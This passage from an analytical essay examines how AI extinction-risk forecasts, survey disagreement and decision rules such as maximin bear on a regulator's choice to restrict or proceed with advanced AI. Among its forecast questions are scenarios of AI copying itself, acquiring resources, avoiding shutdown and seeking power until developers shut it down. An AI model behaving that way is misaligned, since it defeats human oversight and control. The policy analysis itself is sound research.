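| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity | 25% |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others. Its question didn't specify AI as the cause, and it combined extinction with disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Most respondents had also chosen careers working on these risks, so the 25% figure is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

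Part of the disagreement is about timing. In the 2023 study, both camps thought AI would very likely outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, to a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years that included huge population losses and very low well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

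Wording can matter as much as expertise. When the tournament's organisers asked the general public about extinction, the median answer was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds and gave different examples. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also vary. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defined it as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The 2026 survey required AGI to be able to automate over 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy, a capability someone could expect much later.

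Newer panels try to track such differences over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute had to revise its report after critics found an error involving a question framed as a prediction of other people's judgements. In a later wave, reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity and, separately, the chance of one that AI directly causes. They also answered some questions under specific scenarios for AI progress, which helps to separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous it would be.

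Other surveys cover decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed people who work on national security. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 40% of them saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* adds that 61% put the probability at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. A decision depends on how a person's estimate compares with their own threshold, so people with estimates of 2% and 20% could give the same answer. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. People could share that view while disagreeing widely about p.

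### Whether such numbers can guide policy

In September 2026, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic wrote on X that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. Scribner (2026) describes the growing public interest in such figures, which people in the industry call "p(doom)", in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the number sounds scientific but is not based on any data.

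Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it. Insurers use records of similar cases, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from a large asteroid because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no comparable theory covers the development and control of AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and when Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament participants' reasons, they found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

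A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. If events of every probability are equally common, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better using a logarithmic score, and about a trillion using a score based on squared errors. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections can therefore still give a 1% chance to an event whose true probability is one in a million.

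They also suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. The logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for calling an event nearly impossible if it then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher probability. A government that restricts people's freedom also owes them an explanation, which a guess can't provide.

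Defenders of forecasting reply that people make predictions about AI anyway, and that words such as "negligible" hide how much they disagree. They point to Metaculus, a forecasting website, where the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. That question also had no close precedent, but it had an answer within weeks, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones for much the same reason. For example, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Comparing such forecasts with events shows whether a group tends to expect progress too early or too late, but not whether its estimate of extinction is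 right.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice depends on a view of the risk. They want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. One reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high.

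Another reader raised a problem that matters more for the agency, which is that an overall probability of catastrophe already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. If astronomers were sure that governments would deflect every dangerous asteroid, they would put the chance of an impact close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme. Similarly, in the 2023 study, six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave as a reason that politicians and ordinary people were paying more attention to the danger since GPT-4 came out. A regulator who relaxed the rules because of that fall would be undoing what caused it. The agency needs the probability of a hazard if it proceeds, which most published figures don't give.

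The objection is right that these numbers aren't authoritative by themselves, but the agency can't avoid the question by ignoring them, because either choice implies a judgment about whether p is below 0.10.

### An average or a credal set

People usually combine many estimates by averaging them. If forecasters make partly independent mistakes, some of the mistakes cancel out, and the average draws on more information than any one person has. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that averaging works here, because forecasters may share biases. The two camps of 2023 give this doubt some support, since a very informative question for each camp was whether its own peers would change their minds.

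The result also depends on how one averages the two estimates. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is 10.06%, just above the agency's cut-off, so the agency would restrict, and its usual forecast (the one that catches 80% of hazards) would be worth 6.3. Another method converts the probabilities to odds and takes their geometric mean, the square root of their product. That gives 1.7%, so the agency would proceed, and the forecast would be worth only 0.24. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses both methods, the ordinary average to combine a group's forecasts and the geometric mean of odds to find a compromise between two people.

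Treating the estimates as a credal set avoids this choice and seems natural for a regulator who must answer to both camps. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) notes that a set of probabilities can be read as a collective report from several forecasters who disagree. But a credal set is supposed to contain the distributions that the evidence leaves open, and a survey shows only which ones the respondents hold.

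The range of survey answers can be narrower or wider than the range of probabilities the evidence leaves open. The lowest answer in the February 2026 survey was 5%, so a set built from that survey would leave out the estimates of the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament and nearly every sceptic. They would be missing because the organisers invited different people, not because evidence had ruled them out. A single respondent who answered 95% would stretch the set to 95%, whether or not they had a good reason.

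A survey that records one number per person can also hide how unsure each person is. Murphy and colleagues found that roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half from disagreement between experts. Much of the experts' own uncertainty is ordinary uncertainty about what will happen, which a single prior can express. But some people have no single prior to report. When McCaslin and colleagues asked 24 people for the probability of extinction by AI, one would say only that it was between 0.1% and 50%, a range wider than the gap between the two camps' medians.

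Disagreement is better evidence that a question is open when the people who disagree have seen the same material and understand each other's arguments. The 2023 study comes closest to meeting these conditions. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, but they still disagreed by a factor of more than 100. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of this gap to broader differences in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the fate of less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrives. The evidence doesn't obviously settle which starting point is better, so it is reasonable to keep both medians in the set. It is less reasonable to treat them as the set's limits, because half the sceptics gave estimates below their group's median and half the concerned gave estimates above theirs.

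### The forecast's value to each camp

As an illustration, suppose nevertheless that the agency's range for p runs from 0.0012 to 0.20, with the payoffs and the forecast unchanged.

| | Median sceptic | Median concerned expert | Fixed-measure envelope | Γ-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice without information | Proceed | Restrict | Depends on the prior | Restrict |
| Value of perfect information | 0.11 | 8.0 | 0.11 to 9.0 | 8.0 |
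| Value of the forecast | 0 | 3.6 | 0 to 6.3 | 3.6 |

The forecast is worthless to the sceptic, who would proceed even after an alarm because it would raise p only from 0.12% to about 1%. As before, Γ-maximin depends only on the top of the range, so it gives the same values as the concerned expert's prior.

The envelope is highest at p = 0.10, a probability that neither median participant holds, and each camp's maximum is below that peak. An analyst who used the ordinary average of 10.06% would report a value of 6.3, although the two groups would pay at most 0 and 3.6.

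The forecast might not end the argument either. If it raised no alarm, p would fall to 0.03% for the sceptic and 5% for the concerned expert, and both would proceed. If it raised an alarm, p would be 1% for the sceptic and 67% for the concerned expert. They would be further apart than before and would still recommend opposite choices. The sceptic thinks there is a 90% chance that the forecast will produce agreement, and the concerned expert thinks the chance is 76%.

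These results assume that a hazard is only nine times as bad as a harmless technology is good, which is far too mild for human extinction. If the loss were more than about 830 times the gain, the cut-off would fall below 0.12% and both camps would restrict. Some sceptics in the 2023 study reasoned this way. One called a 1% risk high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying. A loss that large also reverses who benefits from the forecast. With a loss of 9,000, the forecast would be worth 6.8 to the sceptic, who would proceed if it gave no warning, and nothing to the concerned expert, who would restrict whatever it showed.

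### Which questions would change people's minds

McCaslin and colleagues tried to measure how much people would learn about AI risk from particular pieces of information. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each between 2022 and 2023. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change this estimate a lot and were at least 10% likely to happen. Such events can be drawn as a conditional tree, a diagram that shows the revised probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

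The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute rating each one, then spent longer on a shortlist. Eleven concerned experts each rated a few questions from the shortlist. On average, the sceptics put the chance of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 16.8%.

To score a question, let U be extinction by AI and c the event that the question asks about. The value of information is

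P(c) × K(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × K(P(U | not c), P(U)),

where K(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability q is from an old one p. A question therefore scores well if it would move the estimate a long way and is likely enough to do so. McCaslin and colleagues then divide the score by its highest possible value, which is what the person would gain from being told whether U will happen:

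−P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U)).

The result is the share of the person's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. Rosenberg and colleagues, who used the same measure, give the example of someone with an estimate of 25% who sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower it to 6.2%. If the event didn't happen, the estimate would rise to 29.7%. Learning whether the event happens would remove about 5% of this person's uncertainty on average.

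| Event | By | Sceptics | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accidentally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | Not rated |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think pathogens that could cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
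| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Whether alignment succeeds, meaning that AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, ranked as the most informative question for the concerned experts but only ninth of 15 for the sceptics, who would learn most from questions about actual harm. Sceptics think a world without aligned AGI in 2070 would probably have no AGI at all, so that outcome would, on average, make them slightly less worried. A funder who combined the two groups before ranking the questions would miss this difference and might pay for research that one group considers irrelevant.

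Guessing what the other camp would find useful didn't work well either. Colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views helped choose the shortlist on their behalf. One question was drawn at random from those that both the stand-ins and the sceptics had ranked in the bottom half, but the concerned experts themselves rated it second among the questions for 2030.

The ratings are fragile. One sceptic accounts for most of the 3.55% in the second row. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which gives a score of 25%. The other seven sceptics' scores averaged about 0.5%. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant. A firmer result is that the sceptics found the interview-based questions for 2030 nine times as informative, on average, as popular questions from forecasting websites.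 The experts expected to learn much more from questions about 2050 to 2070 than from those about 2030, but the answers to the later questions will come too late for anyone who has to decide before then.

A high score doesn't make a question worth paying to answer, because the formula doesn't include acts or payoffs. By this measure, the agency's forecast would remove about 18% of the median sceptic's uncertainty, nearly three times as much as the best question in the table. But with the original payoffs, the forecast is worth nothing to the median sceptic, who would proceed whatever it showed.

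Few of the answers would clearly change the agency's choice. When the sceptics considered four of their top questions together, their average estimate was 0.94%, partly because two sceptics had become more worried since the first survey. If all four events happened, the estimate would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%. The most reassuring answer among the experts' top questions for 2030, 2050 and 2070 would lower their average to about 10% too, so each group would only just reach the cut-off.

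Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would bring the camps together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, leaving about 95% of the disagreement. Sceptics would take such a finding seriously because it would be a demonstration rather than a theory, and its absence would reassure the concerned camp.

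### Getting honest ranges and finding missing scenarios

If many forecasters privately hold a range of probabilities, it would help to ask for it, but it is hard to reward an honest answer. Forecasting contests use proper scoring rules, under which people expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. Singh and colleagues prove that no fixed rule can strictly reward honesty in the same way for ranges, and others had found similar results before them.

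Suppose one forecaster's honest answer is "2% to 30%" and another is sure that the answer is 10%. For a scoring rule to reward honesty from the first, reporting the range must have at least as good an expected score as reporting 10%, under every probability in the range, including 10%. To reward honesty from the second, reporting 10% must have a strictly better expected score than reporting the range. At a probability of 10%, both requirements compare the same two expected scores, so they can't both hold.

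Singh and colleagues propose involving the person who will use the forecast. The agency could pay the forecaster a share of its payoff and say in advance how it will act on a range. But if it announced that it would use Γ-maximin, someone with a range of 0.02 to 0.30 could report 0.30 alone without changing the agency's choices. So the agency should announce only that it will draw the weights on the two ends at random after it receives the report. Because any weighting might come up, misreporting either end could lead to a worse decision and a smaller payment.

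This works only if different probabilities lead to different best acts. The agency has only two acts and would choose the same one at 0.12 as at 0.30, so it would need finer options, such as how widely to allow the technology. Payment also has to wait for the outcome, and nobody could be paid after extinction. The tournament avoided this problem by rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' answers, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that encourages groupthink when there is little evidence. The method of Singh and colleagues is better suited to the nearer events in conditional trees, because people will live to see them.

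Even an honestly reported range covers only events that someone has thought to ask about. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that this limit is the main obstacle to estimating harm from advanced AI. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. To keep moving events out of the last group, they propose that one team write detailed scenarios, insurance underwriters separately estimate each one's probability and cost, and decision-makers combine the results.

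The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. One exercise describes a car bomb with radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, down to the direction of the wind, and asks each company to estimate its losses. In a simple version of the underwriters' model, catastrophes occur at random at some average rate, and the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

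where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the cost of one. The expected loss per year is the rate multiplied by the average cost. For a scenario that would cost $200 billion, a rate of once in 500 years means an expected loss of $0.4 billion a year, and a rate of once in 20 years means $10 billion.

An underwriter has no better data on AI catastrophes than any other forecaster, so the rate may remain as disputed as p. Underwriting still helps critics see what a number refers to and challenge a particular step, which is close to the explanation Narayanan and Kapoor want from forecasters. Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriting to restrain exaggerated fears, since a vague sense of doom has to be spelled out as a specific chain of events before anyone prices it.

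Ordinary value-of-information formulas can't measure the value of such scenario writing, because they need a probability for every possible result of a study, and nobody can assign one to a scenario they haven't thought of. Interviews by McCaslin and colleagues suggest that there are overlooked possibilities to find. The interviews produced 31 ideas for questions about alignment, and one of the researchers judged that existing questions on forecasting websites mostly or entirely missed 17 of them.

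## Whether forecasting matters to a worst-case AI policy

The agency still has to decide how to act on an honest range for p. Many people would say that if a hazard could cause human extinction, the agency should guard against the worst outcome wherever in the range p lies. An agency that follows this advice strictly may have no use for any forecast, but only if restricting the technology is safe.

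### The precautionary case

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, applies a general safety rule to AI: "The more disastrous a potential failure, the more improbable it needs to be" before anyone can safely ignore it. An agency that maximizes its expected payoff already follows this rule. If the hazard would cause a loss of 90, the agency proceeds when p is below 0.10. If the loss would be 9,990, it proceeds only when p is below 0.001. The agency still needs forecasts to judge whether p is below the cut-off.

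Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson replies that when a technology carries an uncertain but nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers can use maximin and choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. He argues that this justifies regulating AI now instead of waiting for better risk estimates.

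Several recent proposals would halt the most advanced AI development until someone shows that it is safe. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports on a statement organized by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The statement calls for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, who describes the statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures".

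In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty with a similar aim. They write, "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable". Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitors those above 10²². Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that four nonprofits asked a California judge in November 2026 to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models.

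Few of these people state a formal decision rule. Scher and colleagues argue from probabilities when they point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely. Tokson's argument also relies on probabilities, since someone has to judge whether a risk is "nontrivial".

### When maximin is reasonable

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *‘We simply do not know’*, considers regulators who can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Sunstein starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin was plausible under three conditions:

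- There are no reliable probabilities.
- The person choosing cares very little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the worst outcome must be a credible threat.

Sunstein thinks the second condition is too strict for most real disputes. Eliminating the worst-case scenarios from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A society that faced 20 possible catastrophes and applied maximin to each could spend all its money on the first and have none left for serious dangers it knew to be likely.

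Sunstein wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what they would give up to avoid it. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin favours a ban, but a regulator who can easily bear the loss might reasonably allow the technology. If the worst case is a genuine catastrophe and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable, even if some prove unnecessary.

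Maximin can lead an agency to ignore a forecast that could have secured the gain of 10 from a harmless technology. This matters little if the agency meets Rawls's second condition, because it then cares little about that gain. If the agency cares a lot about the gain, it loses more, but it also lacks Rawls's reason for using maximin.

### Why information can become worthless

Under Γ-maximin, the value of information to the agency depends on the highest p it allows. If this highest p is at least 0.10, perfect information is worth 10(1 − p), and the forecast is worth 9 − 27p if p is below 1/3 and zero otherwise.

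| Highest p allowed | Perfect information | The forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7 | 0.9 |
| 1/3 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

When p could be 1, the agency can guarantee a payoff of 0 by restricting. Learning whether the technology is hazardous before deciding wouldn't raise that guarantee, because the technology might turn out to be hazardous. In general, perfect information has no value under maximin if some act already guarantees the best payoff available in the least favourable state.

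Savage thought this made maximin "utterly untenable for statistics". *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972 edition) gives the example of a person about to use a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new ladder costs 1. Using the old one gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Under maximin, the person throws the old ladder away however strongly tests suggest that it is sound, which Savage called "absurd on the face of it". This happens because, if a test has any chance of passing a defective ladder, the expected loss from relying on it could be more than 1.

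More testing doesn't help, because a prior of exactly 1 never changes. Someone who is certain that the technology is hazardous will dismiss any number of reassuring results as errors. Under Γ-maximin, this one prior determines what the agency does.

Savage preferred minimax regret, under which the forecast can still have some value. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, objected that regret has the same flaw, since for every decision with at least three states there is some experiment that a person minimizing regret would ignore. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, replies that one can always devise an experiment that such a person would pay for. Under maximin, no experiment has any value in some problems, including the agency's. Sadler adds that people with a single prior also refuse to pay for some relevant experiments. The median AI sceptic,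 for example, would refuse to pay for the agency's forecast.

### When restricting could also be disastrous

So far, restricting has been completely safe in this example. Suppose there is also a state in which the technology is harmless and would prevent some other disaster. Proceeding then yields 10 and restricting loses 90. The forecast raises a false alarm in 10% of these cases, the same rate as for other harmless technologies.

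| Plan | Harmless | Hazardous | Delay is disastrous | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −90 | 10 | −90 |
| Restrict | 0 | 0 | −90 | −90 |
| Follow the forecast | 9 | −18 | 0 | −18 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the evidence allows every distribution over the three states, perfect information is now worth 90. The forecast, which was worth nothing when the agency allowed p to be 1, is worth 72. Both have value because, as in Iskandar's two-state example, each act has its worst result in a different state, so no act is safe without information.

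Randomizing makes these values smaller, but they remain positive. Without information, the agency does best by proceeding with probability 9/19, or about 47%, which limits its expected loss to about 43 in both bad states. Perfect information is therefore worth about 43. With the forecast, the agency would restrict after an alarm and proceed with probability 5/6 if there is no alarm. This limits its expected loss to 15, so the forecast is worth about 28.

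Information can matter even if delay is less harmful than the hazard. If restricting lost c instead of 90 in the third state, where c is at most 90, and randomizing were ruled out, perfect information would be worth c. The forecast would be worth c − 18 if c were above 18.

The agency also doesn't have to allow every distribution. Suppose p is still between 0.02 and 0.30, and the chance that delay is disastrous could be anything up to 5%. Perfect information is then worth 11.5 instead of 7, and the forecast is worth 4.95 instead of 0.9.

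Information can be valuable even to people who will never change their minds. In another of Savage's examples, Peter and Paul must place one joint bet on which side won a vote. Peter is certain that 55% voted in favour, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against. They can first look at a random sample of 1,001 ballots. Both can accept a plan to bet on whichever side leads in the sample, because each thinks the plan has only about a 0.08% chance of picking the wrong side. Even if they could refuse the bet and lose nothing, Γ-maximin would favour following the sample, since both expect to win.

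The agency's original problem is different because restricting is safe and someone certain of a hazard expects to lose by following the forecast.

### What people say about the dangers of delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that advanced AI might cure. In Bostrom's simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, unless it kills everyone at once. If x is the chance that it does, building it raises life expectancy when

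(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

These figures don't make information valuable under maximin. In this model, people who never build superintelligence get 40 years whatever it would have done, while those who build it could get 1,400 years or none. A person using maximin takes the 40 years and has no use for a forecast. Restricting leads to deaths during the delay in every state, and a loss that occurs in every state doesn't create the exception. If restricting lowered the agency's payoff by 20 in every state, it would still restrict when p could be 1, and perfect information would still be worth nothing.

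The answer depends on whether a halt could lead to a catastrophe that AI would have prevented. Bostrom expects the existential risk from other technologies to grow, and thinks aligned superintelligence could counter new biological weapons and help avoid wars. If a pandemic killed most people because a halt had kept researchers from developing an effective defence, restricting AI would have been the disastrous choice.

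A halt could also cause harm directly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the tracking of chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments, although they think the current path carries a greater risk of authoritarianism. A secret project might build superintelligence despite the treaty, and world leaders might then have to weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

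The life-expectancy calculation counts only people alive today. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic worried that people would quote it to support acceleration while ignoring almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that this narrow view could be part of a more complex one, but isn't one to endorse all things considered. Counting future people can shift the emphasis from speed to safety. Bostrom's earlier *Astronomical Waste* had argued that each year of delay is an enormous loss, but that utilitarians should still put safety before speed, because an existential catastrophe would lose the whole future.

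### What would justify ending a halt

Proposals to halt AI development until it is safe rely on evidence to decide when the halt can end. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it, including a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems and an established consensus that its methods work.

How good this evidence must be depends on the highest p the agency considers possible. Suppose restricting is safe and a safety test passes 90% of harmless systems. Under Γ-maximin, the agency gains by relying on the test only if the test passes few enough hazardous systems.

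| Highest p allowed | Share of hazardous systems the test may pass |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | Less than 20% |
| 0.50 | Less than 10% |
| 0.90 | Less than 1.1% |
| 0.99 | Less than 0.1% |
| 1 | None, and even then there is no gain |

The agency's forecast gives no warning in 20% of hazardous cases, which is why it becomes worthless when the highest p reaches one third. If the agency had a second, independent forecast and proceeded only when neither gave a warning, its expected payoff would be 8.1 − 11.7p, which stays positive until p reaches about 0.69. At a highest p of one third, the two forecasts together are worth 4.2, so an agency that evaluated forecasts one at a time would miss their combined value.

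Someone who wants a halt until there is good but imperfect evidence of safety can't be applying Γ-maximin to a set of probabilities that includes p = 1. They must either think the highest credible p is below 1 or be willing to accept some risk.

### Ruling out the extreme probabilities

Forecasts may be worth little to the agency in advance even if it rules out certainty of a hazard. If the highest p were 0.999, seven silent forecasts in a row would bring it below the cut-off of 0.10, provided their errors were independent. But before seeing any results, the agency would value a set of seven at only about 0.004, because it would have to plan for a technology that was almost certainly hazardous.

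A lower limit would make more difference. Sunstein thinks that complete uncertainty is rare and that a regulator can often bound a risk, for example between 1% and 5%. With that range, the agency would proceed even under Γ-maximin, and the forecast would be worth 2.65.

Justifying the limit is harder. Savage imagined a researcher who considers every reasonable opinion in a field but leaves out those that all their colleagues would consider absurd. That rule works for superstitions but is harder to apply to AI, because Bostrom names two writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard superintelligence as almost certain doom. An agency that excluded their view would need to explain what is wrong with their argument, because disagreement from most people isn't enough to make a view absurd.

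The detailed scenarios Carpenter and colleagues propose might help with that explanation, but an agency using Γ-maximin may not be able to justify paying for such work in advance. If the work might leave the highest p at 1, its guaranteed value is zero, even though the agency could proceed with a guaranteed expected payoff of 5 if the work showed that p was at most 0.05.

Evidence can still change which threats seem credible. Sunstein notes that writers once used genetically modified crops and nuclear power as leading examples for maximin, and that both examples now look badly out of date.

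### Choices that can be revised

A regulator who can reverse a decision has more reason to learn. Sunstein observes that waiting can turn unknown probabilities into known ones. In guidance that applied until 2023, the US government told agencies to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but also warned that deferral has costs.

People disagree about which AI decisions would be easier to reverse. Scher and colleagues oppose delaying a pause because nobody can reliably predict when systems will become dangerous. Once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control its use as well as any further training. They also report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and would no longer be monitored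 under their proposed treaty. This is one reason they want to restrict research as well as computing power.

Bostrom finds that, under many assumptions, the best policy is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. A late pause would let researchers test the system they were worried about, but it would work only if the system were still under control and its developers were willing to stop.

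Suppose the agency could run a trial and stop it early, losing 5 if the technology was hazardous and otherwise getting the same outcome as proceeding. If restricting is safe and p could be 1, a strict worst-case agency still restricts, because 0 is better than −5. If delay could be disastrous, the trial improves the worst case from −90 to −5, so having that option is worth 85.

### Forecasts about safeguards

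Forecasts can be about things other than p. Suppose restricting is safe, but the agency could also proceed with one of two safeguards, each costing 5. One fully prevents the hazard and the other does nothing, but nobody knows which. Using both would cost 10, which would cancel the technology's entire benefit.

Without information, the agency can guarantee only a payoff of 0, by restricting the technology or by using both safeguards. If it learns which safeguard works, it can proceed with that one for a payoff of 5, whether or not the technology is hazardous. The information is therefore worth 5 even if p could be 1, although it is not evidence about p. It has to be very reliable, since choosing the wrong safeguard for a hazardous technology has a payoff of −95. A study that identified the right safeguard 95% of the time would be worth nothing in the worst case.

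The example also assumes that one of the safeguards works. If the agency has to allow for the possibility that neither does, information about them is worth nothing under maximin. Scher and colleagues hold that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Someone who agrees may still expect safeguards research to succeed eventually, but can't treat that success as guaranteed.

Carpenter and colleagues recommend writing scenarios with enough causal detail to show how people might prevent or limit the harm. Such scenarios could help a worst-case regulator who would ignore a new estimate of p, because they can reveal an option that is good enough in the hazardous state.

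### Facts that would settle the disagreement

The strongest reason to think a halt is safe is that it might not block the most useful forms of AI. Scher and colleagues would keep current systems available and allow specialized ones such as self-driving cars. If specialized systems could also detect new pathogens and speed up vaccine development, a halt would be less likely to leave people defenceless. Researchers could test this by comparing how much specialized and general systems contribute to these tasks.

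The value of forecasting p also depends on how well governments can enforce a halt. Inspectors could test this by checking how many existing AI chips governments can locate and how often a deliberately hidden test facility escapes detection. Frequent failures would make it more likely that a halt stops only the cautious developers. Restricting could then no longer guarantee safety, so a forecast of p would be more valuable to a worst-case regulator.

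How long to wait depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's model, the longest delays are best when progress is fairly slow but still useful, because fast progress makes a long delay unnecessary and very slow progress usually makes it pointless. Forecasts of this progress can be checked within a few years, for example by predicting how many deliberately planted dangers a safety test will miss. A low miss rate, measured on systems like those a regulator has to judge, could justify ending a halt even if people still disagreed widely about p. A worst-case regulator would have no reason to commission another estimate of p if restricting is safe, p could be close to 1, and tests keep missing planted dangers.
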